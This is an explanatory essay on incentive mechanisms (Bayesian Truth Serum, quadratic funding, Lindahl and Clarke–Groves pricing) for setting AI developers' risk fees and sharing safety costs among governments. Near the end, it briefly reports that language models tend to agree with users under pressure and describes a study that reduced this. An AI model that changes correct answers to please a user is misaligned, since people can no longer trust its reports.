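The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, does not reward the most popular answer. It asks each respondent a multiple-choice question, and also asks how they think everyone else will answer it. It then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. A respondent who chooses answer k and predicts that a share yⱼ of people will choose each answer j receives

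ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who choose answer j, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of respondents' predictions of that share. The first term, the information score, is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than predicted. The second term, the prediction score, is highest when the respondent's predictions match the actual shares.

Suppose an agency asks a large number of experts whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. The world is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. In an alarming world, 80% of experts see alarming evidence, which convinces them the answer is yes, and the rest see reassuring evidence. In a reassuring world, only 20% see alarming evidence. An expert who has seen alarming evidence thinks the world is alarming with probability 80%, so she expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the others to say yes. An expert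 who has seen reassuring evidence expects 32% of them to say yes.

If everyone is honest and the world is alarming, 80% say yes, but the geometric mean of their predictions is 58%. The information score for yes is therefore ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31. The table shows the other scores.

| Answer | Score in an alarming world | Score in a reassuring world | Expected by an expert with alarming evidence |
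|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.31 | −0.62 | 0.13 |
| No | −0.62 | 0.31 | −0.43 |

An expert with alarming evidence loses 0.56 points on average by answering "no". She treats her own evidence as a sign of what others have seen, so she expects more people to answer "yes" than the group as a whole will predict. For the same reason, an expert with reassuring evidence does best by answering "no". This holds even if she expects to be in the minority, which is the method's main advantage over rewarding agreement.

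Honesty is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium here, but not the only one. If every expert gave the opposite of their honest answer and adjusted their predictions to match, their scores would not change. If all of them said no and predicted that everyone would, each would score zero. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) notes that the scores in this version always add up to zero, whatever people report. The average score is therefore zero even when everyone is honest, so respondents who all agree to lie lose nothing as a group.

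The example also assumes that everyone started with the same view and differs only in the evidence they have seen. The tournament casts doubt on this assumption, because people who disagreed only because they had seen different evidence should have moved closer after months of sharing it. If A's higher estimate comes from a different prior view, A need not expect anyone else to share that view, and the serum may give A no reason to report the estimate.

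### Evidence on paying people this way

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods that elicit beliefs without checking them against the truth, and concludes that nobody should yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence that they improve honesty is sparse and weak, partly because most methods are hard to explain. If respondents don't understand how their answers affect their pay, the incentive can't work as the theory predicts.

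In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works quite well. In a 2013 study by Ray Weaver and Prelec, participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying them for every name they claimed to recognise led them to claim more invented ones, but this effect almost disappeared when the researchers also told them that the serum rewarded honesty. However, a government with economists and lawyers would check that claim and discover that it holds only if enough others are honest.

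People who understand such payments sometimes learn to exploit them. In a 2014 experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues, participants repeatedly played a simple game that paid them for matching reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while a control group that received a flat fee was more truthful. Reporting the truth took no effort in that game, so incentives might do better where respondents have to work to form an opinion.

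Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, studied effort over a longer period. They had 891 online workers spend a week forecasting the answers to 18 questions about sport, politics, the economy and entertainment. One group was paid according to outcomes, a second received daily payments based on other workers' forecasts, and a third received both. Workers in a fourth group were paid on outcomes and told each day how their forecasts ranked against their peers'. Daily payments made people update their forecasts more often, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. The group averages ranged from 0.717 to 0.726, below the 0.75 that a forecaster would score by stating 50% for everything. With forecasts this poor, the experiment can show that payments increase activity, but little about whether they bring out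 knowledge.

The serum can also produce strange scores with real experts. Lehmann describes a 2019 study that used it for long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% earned high scores, but those who predicted a rise of 26–50% earned negative ones. If the serum's assumptions had held, the middle forecast should not have scored worse than both of the others.

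### A truth serum for AI developers' fees

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes using the serum in a survey that would help set the price of government insurance against AI disasters. Companies that train AI models above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, in exchange for cover against disasters too large for private insurers. The fee would rise with the estimated risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and independent experts and the developers themselves would estimate their probability in a regular survey. Respondents would answer questions such as how likely a given disaster is within a certain time for a model trained with a given amount of computing power.

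Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and the survey would let them use that knowledge in their risk estimates without revealing it. But they have a reason to understate the risk, since they pay the fee. Trout suggests three main defences: offering much larger payouts for honest answers, excluding a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, and making the great majority of respondents independent.

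As an example of larger payouts, suppose there are 100 respondents, 20 of them developers, and each developer's fee is 1,000 units times the share of respondents who answer yes in the earlier example. A developer with alarming evidence saves 10 units by saying no, but if everyone else is honest, this lowers its expected score by 0.56 points. A payout of about 18 units per point is therefore enough to make honesty worthwhile. The agency can afford this because one developer has so little influence on the fee. But if it used the same scale for everyone, an honest expert who happened to see reassuring evidence in an alarming world would owe about 20 units. The agency could avoid this by applying the larger scale only to developers.

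Bigger payouts also work better here than under an ordinary scoring rule, because a developer that must answer yes or no can't tell a small lie. This advantage arises partly because the example allows only two kinds of evidence. In reality, some developers would put the risk just above the 10% threshold. They would expect much the same answers from others as a developer just below it, so saying no would barely reduce their expected payout.

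The payout needed is much larger if the developers collude. A developer with alarming evidence expects 68% of the other developers to have some too, so if all 20 agree to say "no", it expects to save 136 units. If everyone anticipates the collusion and adjusts their predictions, the payout has to be about 450 units per point to make the agreement unprofitable. If the independent experts don't anticipate it, "no" is more common than they predicted, so it pays more, and the required payout rises to about 1,600. Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion and reward whistleblowers, which could deter explicit agreements between companies within one country. But the survey would be regular, and companies that all benefit from low estimates might not need an explicit agreement.

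If a developer's fee doesn't depend on its own estimate, the developer gains nothing directly from lying. Trout sees the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers would all pay less if they all understated the risk, but each can raise its competitors' fees by reporting a higher risk. This discourages understatement, but it also gives developers that want to burden competitors a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A, B and C each pay one unit per percentage point of the other two's average estimate, and A values every unit added to a rival's payment at 0.2 units. With a quadratic score and b = 400, A would overstate the risk by 2.5 points, a much smaller error than the 12.5 points by which it would understate the risk if it paid on its own estimate.

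With honest reports, this rule charges A 7.5 units, B 10 and C 12.5, so A, which sees the most risk, pays the least. That defeats the purpose of charging parties by how much they expect to benefit from protection. It is less of a problem for Trout's fee, which is meant to reflect how dangerous a developer's model is. But the developer often has the best information about that model, and the rule leaves this information out of the developer's own fee, where it is most relevant.

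An independent majority protects the survey even if some developers always lie. If all 20 developers say no regardless and everyone knows it, another respondent with alarming evidence still loses 0.35 points by saying no, compared with 0.56 when everyone is honest. But outsiders usually know less than developers, and the less they know about a secret, the weaker the serum's incentive for a developer to reveal it. Suppose a developer's own tests have convinced it that the world is alarming. If independent experts are honest and say yes 80% of the time in an alarming world and 20% in a reassuring one, the developer loses 0.93 points by saying no. If the experts' evidence is so weak that these figures are 55% and 45%, it loses only 0.20.

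Trout would also bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because the serum relies on people using their own evidence to predict what others will say. If everyone already knew that 30% would answer yes, no answer could be more common than predicted, so every answer would have an information score of zero. The ban would be hard to enforce for AI risk, where researchers regularly publish surveys and public figures announce their own estimates.

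### Matching developers' spending on safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic funding, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl developed for public goods. Developers choose which research projects to support, and the government tops up each project until its total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Many small contributions therefore get a larger top-up than one large contribution of the same total.

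In the three-party example, this produces the efficient level of effort without asking anyone for a probability. A's benefit from effort r is 6√r. Since √r is now the sum of the square roots of the three contributions, A gains 6√c by contributing c, whatever the others do. It does best when √c = 3, so it contributes 9. Likewise, B contributes 4 and C contributes 1. The total is (3 + 2 + 1)² = 36, which is the efficient effort. Each party contributes the same amount it would have spent acting alone.

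The three parties supply only 14 of the 36 units, so the mechanism is not budget-balanced on its own. Trout covers the other 22 with fee revenue. The mechanism is also vulnerable to fraud. If A pretended to be two contributors giving 4.5 units each, the total would rise to about 52 and the top-up from 22 to 38.5. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against this, and against contributors who secretly fund each other's projects.

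Combining the two mechanisms has another weakness. Developers want research that lowers their fees, which depend on what survey respondents believe. If respondents judge the risk well, a developer gains most from research that makes its models safer, but if they judge it poorly, the developer may gain more from research that makes its models look safer. Trout is confident in the theory but calls for more tests of both the serum and quadratic funding.

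### When there are only a few respondents

Only a few governments have leading AI companies, and the original serum can fail in such a small group. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents. One has evidence for yes and thinks each of the others has a 76% chance of saying yes. Her expected score is −0.450 if she answers honestly and 0.298 if she says no. The serum's version for small groups compares her answer with one other person's at a time, and it adds one artificial yes and one artificial no to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The measured share of yes answers can therefore never exceed two-thirds. When the others say yes, they also predict 76%, so yes looks less common than predicted.

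Witkowski and Parkes offer a replacement that works with three or more respondents, but only for yes-or-no questions. To score A's answer, the mechanism takes B's prediction of how many people will say yes, moves it up if A said yes and down if A said no, and applies the quadratic rule to the result, using C's answer as the outcome. A also gets a quadratic score for her own prediction, again with C's answer as the outcome. In the example, the part of the score that depends on her answer averages 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies.

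The replacement does not prevent collusion. If all three say no and predict that nobody will say yes, each receives 2 points, the highest possible score, whereas the respondent in the example would receive about 1.61 for answering honestly. By lying, the parties would also avoid any contribution that depended on their answers. The incentive for honesty can fail even without an agreement, because governments follow each other's public statements closely. If A already knows what B and C will say, its own evidence does not help it predict their answers, and the serum gives it no reason to reveal that evidence.

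All of these methods except peer betting assume that respondents don't care what the sponsor does with their answers. Lehmann emphasises this assumption and treats decisions in which respondents have a stake as a different problem that requires other mechanisms. In peer betting, people bet on how many others will give the same answer. Its designers allow for outside incentives to lie and find that larger rewards make people more truthful, although outside incentives reduce the effort people put into learning the truth.

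### Independent panels and AI forecasters

A simpler approach is to ask an independent panel for the probability rather than the interested parties. The parties could still submit evidence, but they would no longer state the number that determines their contributions. As with the national testing institute suggested earlier, the panel's funding must not depend on its answer. An organiser could then use reciprocal scoring to reward careful work, which is the use that the trial with 1,284 participants supports.

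The parties would then compete over who sits on the panel. If A, B and C all adopted the tournament experts' 3% as the risk of catastrophe, the efficient effort would be 3.24 units. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would be about 0.05 units, roughly 1/62 as much. A government that wanted to spend less could therefore insist on skilled forecasters, and one that wanted to spend more could insist on AI experts. Requiring panelists to be independent of companies wouldn't settle the matter either. In the tournament, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned about AI risk.

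AI systems could make a panel larger and cheaper. The forecasting site Metaculus already compares AI forecasts with those of professional forecasters. An agency could also run an AI system on a secure computer, show it confidential tests from several companies, and publish only the system's estimate.

Good results on questions that are settled within months don't establish that these systems, or human forecasters, can estimate the risk of catastrophe. The systems may also be biased, because their developers have a stake in the answer and control their training, and because language models tend to agree with the person asking. Mytsyk and colleagues reduced this tendency to agree by training a model with the Bayesian Truth Serum, treating several of its answers to the same question as if they came from separate respondents. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed under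 pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

Asking many copies of one model avoids the problem of small groups, and the copies share the same starting view, as Bayesian truth serum requires. But the researchers point out that the answers reflect the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. A hundred copies could agree on a mistake they all learned in training. An agency would need models from several developers, preferably from rival countries, and would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

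Neither kind of panel can determine how much a party would lose in a catastrophe or what protection is worth to it. Even if A, B and C accepted a common estimate of 10%, A could still reduce its proportional share of the cost by claiming that it would lose 200 units rather than 400.

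## Lindahl pricing: charging each party what it says safety is worth

How much a party values safety depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how much it would lose in one. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed dividing the cost of public goods according to what they are worth to each taxpayer. Each party pays its own price per unit, set so that all parties want the same amount. This produces the efficient level of safety effort if the parties are honest, but each can lower its price by understating how much it values safety. Economists have since designed games that should lead even selfish parties to Lindahl's prices, but groups playing these games in the laboratory have not reached them.

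### A separate price for each party

Buyers of an ordinary good such as bread all pay the same price and choose how much to buy. Everyone gets the same amount of a public good, so Lindahl let the price vary between payers instead. *Just Taxation* (Lindahl 1958, an English translation of the 1919 work) begins with two groups of taxpayers, one fairly rich and one fairly poor. The problem is to find the relative price each group should pay, which amounts to dividing the total cost between them.

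If A, B and C each paid a third of the cost of every unit of effort, A would want 81 units, B 36 and C 9. Raising A's price and lowering C's brings these demands together. A party with weight θ that pays a price p per unit gains θ√r − pr from an effort of r, which is highest when

√r = θ/(2p).

All three therefore want the same effort only if their prices are proportional to their weights of 6, 4 and 2. The prices must also add up to 1, the cost of a unit, so they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Each party then wants 36 units, which is the efficient effort, and they contribute 18, 12 and 6.

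The result is efficient because each party asks for effort up to the point where one more unit is worth exactly the price that party pays for it. These prices add up to the cost of a unit, so the total value of one more unit to all the parties equals its cost.

These contributions are the same as under the proportional shares described at the start, but only because the three parties' benefits follow the same curve. In general, a party's Lindahl price depends on what the last unit is worth to it, not on its total benefit. A government that badly wanted basic model testing but saw no use for anything further would pay nothing. The price can also be negative. In an example from *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012), the efficient amount is 9 units, but one of the three participants would prefer 8 even if the good were free. That participant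 receives 2 units of money for every unit of the good. A country with a large AI industry might similarly be owed compensation for the strictest part of a safety agreement.

### Why each party understates its interest

Samuelson's warning about false signals applies to Lindahl pricing. In the same article, as Economic Sociology's *Paul Samuelson* (2017) recounts, he wrote that "No decentralized pricing system can serve to determine optimally" how much of a public good to supply. A party that pretends to want less safety pays a lower price and still benefits from the effort that others pay for. A buyer who pretends to want less bread, by contrast, gets less bread and can hardly change its price.

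Let w be the weight a party states and S the sum of the weights the others state. Effort is (w + S)²/4 and the party pays the fraction w/(w + S) of its cost, so its net benefit is

θ(w + S)/2 − w(w + S)/4.

This changes with w at the rate (2θ − 2w − S)/4, so the party does best by stating

w = θ − S/2,

or zero if that is negative. If the others are honest, A faces S = 6 and states a weight of 3, which gives the stated risk of 7.5% found earlier for proportional shares. B faces S = 8 and C faces S = 10, so both do best to state zero.

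When all three misreport, each has to allow for the others' lies. The only set of reports in which none of them would want to change its own is this:

| Party | Belief | Stated risk | Contribution | Net benefit | Net benefit if all are honest | Net benefit without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 13.3% | 8.9 | 11.1 | 18 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 11.1 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5% | 0% | 0 | 6.7 | 6 | 6 |
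| All three | | | 11.1 | 28.9 | 36 | 27 |

Effort falls from 36 units to about 11, so it removes a third of the risk instead of 60%. Honest cooperation would have added 9 units to the parties' combined net benefit, but cooperation based on these reports adds only 1.9, and B ends up slightly worse off than with no agreement. A reports fairly honestly because it can no longer rely on the others to pay. The parties' reports also differ much more than their beliefs do. A believes the risk is one and a half times as high as B does, but reports a risk four times as high as B's.

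Adding parties makes this worse. If n parties have equal weights, each states 2/(n + 1) of its true belief, and effort is 4/(n + 1)² of the efficient amount. Three parties that all believe the risk is 10% would each state 5% and together supply a quarter of the efficient effort. Ten such parties would each state 1.8% and together supply about 3% of the efficient effort. In a bread market, by contrast, each buyer's influence on the price shrinks as the number of buyers grows.

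An authority that already knew the weights could use a subsidy described by Baliga and Maskin instead of asking for reports. In the three-party example, it would refund half of what A spends on effort, two-thirds of what B spends and five-sixths of what C spends, and pay for the refunds with fixed taxes. Each party would then face its Lindahl price and want the same total, 36 units. But the authority would need to verify the weights. *A Simple Supermodular Mechanism that Implements Lindahl Allocations* (Van Essen, 2009) points out that if the authority asked for them in a survey, the parties would have the same reason to understate them.

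### What an honest price measures

Even if every party were honest, the prices would not show how likely each thinks a catastrophe is. A party's weight is the product of the probability it gives to a catastrophe, the loss it would suffer, and the fraction of the risk it thinks the first unit of safety effort removes. A party that believes the risk is 30%, but thinks effort is only half as effective as A does, has the same weight as A and would pay the same price. Someone who is certain that a catastrophe will happen and that no safety effort can prevent it would honestly state a weight of zero, as would someone who sees no risk.

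Asking about several safety measures doesn't separate a party's belief from its loss. If A's weight is 6 for testing models and 3 for guarding them against theft, A evidently thinks that testing is twice as effective. But both weights contain the same product of belief and loss, 60, and asking about more measures can't split it. An organiser would need either payments that depend on whether the catastrophe happens, as in a scoring rule or a bet, or independent knowledge of the loss. If the organiser knew only that C would lose between 200 and 800 units, C's honest weight of 2 would fit any belief from 2.5% to 10%, even if everyone agreed on how well the measure worked.

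An organiser may at first need only the product to choose the level of effort and divide its cost. Once the parties learn something new, it matters whether their weights differ because of their beliefs or because of how much they have to lose. If they have different amounts to lose, test results need not bring their prices together. But A, B and C differ only in their beliefs. If they pooled their evidence and settled on 10%, the efficient effort would still be 36 units, but each would now pay 12. If an agreement had fixed the old prices for ten years, A would still have to pay 18 units after changing its belief.

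### Games that lead to Lindahl prices

Economists have looked for rules that lead selfish parties to an efficient outcome without anyone knowing their weights beforehand. Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, found a game that is efficient in Nash equilibrium, when no party can gain by changing its message alone. However, the parties in that game don't pay Lindahl's shares. Leonid Hurwicz in 1979 and Walker (1981) in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations* then designed games whose equilibria do produce Lindahl's prices.

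Applied to the three-party example, Walker's rules are short:

1. Each party sends a number, its request, which may be negative.
2. Effort is the sum of the three requests.
3. Each party's price is 1/3 plus the difference between the other two requests. For A this is C's request minus B's, for B it is A's minus C's, and for C it is B's minus A's.

The differences cancel, so the prices always add up to 1 and the budget balances. A's request has no effect on A's own price, so A gains nothing by pretending to want less. It chooses the request that brings the total to the amount it wants at that price. In equilibrium, A and C request about 12.06 units each and B requests about 11.89, which gives prices of 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C, and a total effort of 36. The organiser can then calculate each party's unstated weight from its price p as 2p√r, which is 6 for A.

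Each party would need to know all three weights to work out these requests in advance. Chen (2002), in *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, notes that the theory assumes the players know everything about one another and the designer knows nothing. Baliga and Maskin consider this assumption most realistic when the parties know one another well and the authority is an outsider. Governments that keep their test results secret from one another are close to the opposite case.

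If the parties instead try to find the equilibrium by trial and error, Walker's rules move them further from it. If all three request one unit too many, effort is 39 rather than 36. Prices don't change, because the differences between requests are the same. Together, the other two parties have requested two units more than in equilibrium, so each party cuts its own request to two units below its equilibrium amount, and effort falls to 30. Each then raises its request to four units above that amount, and effort rises to 48. The next two rounds bring effort to 12 and then 84, with the error doubling each time. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) shows that this instability does not depend on the particular numbers, at least when benefits follow a quadratic curve. With five parties, the error would quadruple each round.

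Later designs add a second message to make the game more stable. Under the economist T. Kim's 1993 rules, each party also predicts the total effort and pays a penalty if it is wrong. A's price then depends on the request that the others' messages imply A has made, rather than on what A actually sends. Chen generalised these rules so that, with suitable settings, a party that raises its messages makes the others want to raise theirs too. In games with this property, called *supermodular* games, players will approach the equilibrium under many different ways of learning from experience.

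To choose the settings, the designer has to know how sharply the parties' benefits curve, which the game was meant to make unnecessary. The settings can also produce very large payments when anyone makes a mistake. In the three-party example, if effort never falls below one unit, Chen's conditions require A's price to fall by at least 7.5 for every extra unit that B requests. If B asks for one unit too many and nobody else changes anything, A's price drops from 0.5 to −7. The organiser then owes A about 256 units and C about 268, and would need about 546 units of outside money to run a programme with a net benefit of 36.

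### Lindahl games in the laboratory

Van Essen and colleagues had students at the University of Arizona play the Walker, Kim and Chen games. Nine groups of three played each game for 40 rounds. The students knew only their own benefits but had a calculator that showed what they would earn from any combination of messages. The efficient amount of the public good, 9 units, would have given a group a total surplus of 243 experimental dollars. The table shows averages for the last 20 rounds.

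| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring budget imbalances | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Budget imbalance | 0 | 48 | 971 |
| Outcomes worse for a participant than no public good | about 30% | about 5% | about 40% |
| Average distance from the Lindahl payment | 97 | 30 | 408 |

The Kim and Chen games led groups to produce fairly sensible amounts of the public good, but did not charge people the right prices. Even in the Kim game, payments differed from the Lindahl payments of 36, −18 and 90 dollars by an average of 30 dollars. Players' requests came closest to equilibrium in the Chen game, but its average budget imbalance was still four times the largest possible surplus. Gentler settings barely helped, and the imbalance still exceeded 243 dollars in 68% of cases.

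*Are We There Yet?* (Van Essen and Walker, 2018) reports that in 1,080 plays of the three games, no group was in equilibrium. With budget imbalances counted as a cost, the average surplus over all 40 rounds was 101 dollars in the Kim game, about 79 in the Walker game and −1,051 in the Chen game. In Healy's experiment, where groups of five played for 50 rounds, the Walker game again failed to stabilize and often left people with less than they started with. The most efficient of the five mechanisms Healy tested was a Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each party for its effect on the others.

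Van Essen and Walker responded with simpler rules that work tolerably well even out of equilibrium. Each party names a quantity and the price per unit it is willing to pay. If the prices cover the cost, the group produces the smallest quantity anyone named, and any excess reduces everyone's price equally. Otherwise, the group produces nothing. The budget always balances, and nobody pays more than they offered. The Lindahl outcome is an equilibrium, since if A offered 0.4 instead of 0.5, the three prices would add up to only 0.9 and the group would produce no effort. But there are many other equilibria, including some with no public good.

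In an experiment with 27 groups, these rules produced an average surplus of 175 dollars out of a possible 243. Only one of 1,080 outcomes left a participant worse off than with no public good. Nine groups found an equilibrium and mostly stayed there, but they all settled on 6 or 7 units rather than the 9 in Lindahl's equilibrium. Alberti and Mantilla (2025) have since studied the same mechanism for a project that participants value unequally, in *A mechanism requesting prices and quantities may increase the provision of heterogeneous public goods*.

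To discourage low offers, these rules rely on everyone losing if the offers fall short. But B and C do as well without an agreement as at Lindahl prices, so they would risk nothing by offering too little. A's net benefit would fall from 18 to 9 if the negotiations failed.

### Proposals for climate agreements

Climate economists have suggested using Lindahl prices to guide how countries divide the work of cutting emissions. Groot and Swart (2018), in *Climate change control*, argue that each country's effort should depend on its willingness to pay to limit climate change, rather than on its past emissions or its ability to cut emissions. Negotiators could do this with tradable emission permits, adjusting each country's share until all countries want the same total.

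Groot and Swart find that poor regions would instead prefer a plan that maximizes global welfare through a worldwide permit market, because it would also transfer income to them from rich regions. But Nishimura's *Kantian Equilibrium, Income Inequality, and Global Public Goods* shows that tradable permits may not redistribute enough to Southern countries to leave everyone better off than with voluntary action.

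*Collective action in an asymmetric world* proposes starting from what countries would do voluntarily and bargaining only over the improvement. It finds that larger nations pledged more for the Paris climate conference relative to both their national income and their past emissions, which suggests that small nations were relying on them. In the three-party example, A would first supply the 9 units it would have supplied anyway, and the parties would divide the other 27 at Lindahl prices. Compared with no cooperation, A would gain 4.5 units, B 3 and C 1.5, so B and C would also have reason to take part.

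However, this gives A a stronger reason to lie if the starting point also depends on the parties' reports. If A stated 7.5%, B would appear to be the most worried party and would have to supply the first 4 units, which would raise A's net benefit from 13.5 to about 21.6. The same lie gains A only 2.25 units under ordinary Lindahl pricing.

Climate negotiators can estimate willingness to pay from national income, energy use, emissions and expected damage, which are hard for a government to manipulate. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly estimate each country's potential loss from its population and income, but they could not infer from such statistics how likely its government thinks a catastrophe is. The organiser could instead use the independent panel suggested earlier. If the panel said 10%, A, B and C would each pay 12 units towards an effort of 36, and none would have to report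 a belief. C, which believes the risk is 5%, would pay 12 units for protection it values at 12, whereas it would get protection worth 6 units for free if it stayed out and A acted alone.

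## Clarke–Groves mechanisms: charging each party for its effect on the others

Under proportional or Lindahl shares, A gains by understating the risk because B and C bear the resulting loss of protection. A Clarke–Groves mechanism adds that loss to A's bill. Each party's net benefit then increases whenever the three parties' total net benefit increases, which makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. William Vickrey developed the principle for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended it in the early 1970s.

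However, the payments rarely add up to the cost of the effort, and two parties can profit by lying together. The proof also assumes that no party's information would change another party's estimate, which is seldom true of AI risk.

### How the payments make honesty optimal

Each party states a probability, which the organiser converts into a weight w: 6 for 15%, 4 for 10% and 2 for 5%. The organiser then chooses the effort r that maximises the total stated benefit minus the cost, and each party pays a third of the cost. The organiser also pays each party the others' stated net benefit, minus an amount H that depends only on the others' reports.

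Let S be the sum of the weights that B and C state. A's true weight is 6, so its net benefit is

(6√r − r/3) + (S√r − 2r/3) − H = (6 + S)√r − r − H.

The organiser chooses r to maximize (w + S)√r − r. If A states w = 6, the organiser maximizes A's net benefit, apart from H, which A cannot influence, so no other report can be better for A, whether or not B and C are honest. Baliga and Maskin give the same proof for any number of communities.

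A loses (w − 6)²/4 units by making any other report. Stating 7.5% gained A 2.25 units under proportional shares, but now A loses 2.25 units by doing so. Stating 30% loses A 9 units. If A misstates the probability by e, it loses 400e² units, the same as under the quadratic scoring rule with b = 400. Unlike that rule, the mechanism doesn't require observing the outcome. A's contribution also doesn't bias its report, because the payments already take it into account.

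The mechanism works only if money can move between the parties. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that without such payments, if there are at least three possible outcomes and parties may rank them in any order, honesty is a dominant strategy only under a rule that lets one party decide everything. Clarke–Groves mechanisms avoid this result by assuming that each party's payoff is a benefit minus a sum of money. That assumption does not fit a government whose parliament would never approve a payment to a rival.

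The mechanism also leads parties to report honestly how much they value safety, which may not match their belief about the risk. Suppose safety effort costs A's AI industry 2√r in lost sales. A's net weight is then 4, so A does best to state 10% while still believing 15%. The resulting effort of 25 units is efficient given everyone's interests, but anyone who took A's report as its estimate of the risk would be wrong.

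### Clarke's charges in the three-party example

If H were zero, the organiser would owe A 12 units, B 24 and C 36. Clarke avoided this by setting H equal to the most the others could have gained if the organiser had ignored the party's report. If B and C paid two-thirds of the cost, their combined gain would be highest, at 13.5, with 20.25 units of effort. With A's report included, effort is 36 and they gain 12. A therefore pays a charge of 1.5, the amount by which its report reduces their gain.

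C's report harms A and B by the same amount, but by lowering the number of units instead of raising it. Without C, A and B would have chosen 56.25 units and gained 37.5. With C, they gain only 36, so C pays 1.5. B pays no charge, because A and C would have chosen 36 units without B. For any weights in this example, a party's charge is one sixth of the squared difference between its weight and the average of the other two. Economists also call this version the pivotal mechanism, because only a party whose report changes the decision pays a charge.

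| Party | Benefit | Share of cost | Charge | Net benefit | Net benefit without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 12 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 9 |
| B | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| All three | 72 | 36 | 3 | 33 | 27 |

The organiser collects 39 units for effort that costs 36. C ends up 1.5 units worse off than if nobody made any effort, and 7.5 worse off than if A acted alone. Someone would therefore have to compel C to take part. Baliga and Maskin argue that efficiency requires such compulsion whenever everyone enjoys a benefit whether or not they pay for it.

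A different H would make all three parties willing to join. Baliga and Maskin set H to what the others would gain if they had to pay the whole cost themselves. A, B and C then pay 9, 4 and 1 units, the same as under quadratic funding, and each is better off than without cooperation. Baliga and Maskin state that this version never needs outside money, but in the three-party example the payments cover only 14 units of the 36-unit cost.

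### The money left over

The organiser cannot return the surplus of 3 units to the parties in equal shares, because each party's report affects the size of the surplus and each would then have a reason to enlarge it. If B and C were honest, A would do best to state 18.75%.

A refund preserves a party's incentive to report honestly only if it depends solely on the other parties' reports. In this example, the organiser can refund each party an eighth of the squared difference between the other two parties' weights, which is 0.5 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for C. The refunds add up to the total charges whatever the parties report, so the budget always balances. A, B and C then pay 13, 10 and 13 units, and C still loses 1.

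The refund works because, with this particular benefit curve, the total net benefit is a quarter of the square of the summed weights, which expands into terms that each involve at most two parties. If benefits rose with the cube root of effort instead, no refund would balance the budget for every set of reports.

With only two parties, balance is impossible even on the original curve. Suppose A and B make an agreement without C, and that A's weight may be 6 or 2 and B's may be 4 or 2. To balance the budget, the amounts H for A and B must add up to the total net benefit in every case:

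| A's weight | B's weight | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |

A's H depends only on B's weight, and B's H depends only on A's. The top two rows contain the same four amounts as the bottom two, so their totals should be equal. But the top two add up to 29 and the bottom two to 25. An agreement between only the United States and China would have this problem.

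Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that Clarke–Groves mechanisms are essentially the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy and always produce the efficient level of effort. In 1979 they proved that no Clarke–Groves mechanism balances the budget in general. A designer who wants both properties therefore usually has to send some money outside the group, for instance to a country whose report doesn't count.

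### Balancing the budget by relaxing dominance

In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed a mechanism that always balances the budget. The organiser pays each party the net benefit the others would get on average, given that party's report and the weights the others might have. This payment doesn't depend on what the others actually report, so they can fund it in equal parts without affecting their own incentives.

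Suppose everyone knows that each party's weight is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, independently of the others. The average net benefit to the other parties is about 25.8 units if a party states 4, and 25.1 if it states 2 or 6. Each party receives the amount for the weight it states and pays half of each of the other two parties' amounts. B gains 0.67 units from these transfers, and A and C lose 0.33 each. With the transfers included, A, B and C pay 12.33, 11.33 and 12.33 units, which add up to exactly 36, and C's loss falls to 0.33 units.

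Honesty is now only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The organiser's calculation assumes that the other two parties' beliefs add up to 20% on average. If A knows that B and C believe 10% and 5%, which add up to five points less, it does best to raise its own report by a third of that difference, from 15% to about 16.7%. If C knows that A and B believe 15% and 10%, it does best to lower its report from 5% to about 3.3%. Spying on a rival's analysts would therefore help a government choose its report, which it would not do under Clarke's rules.

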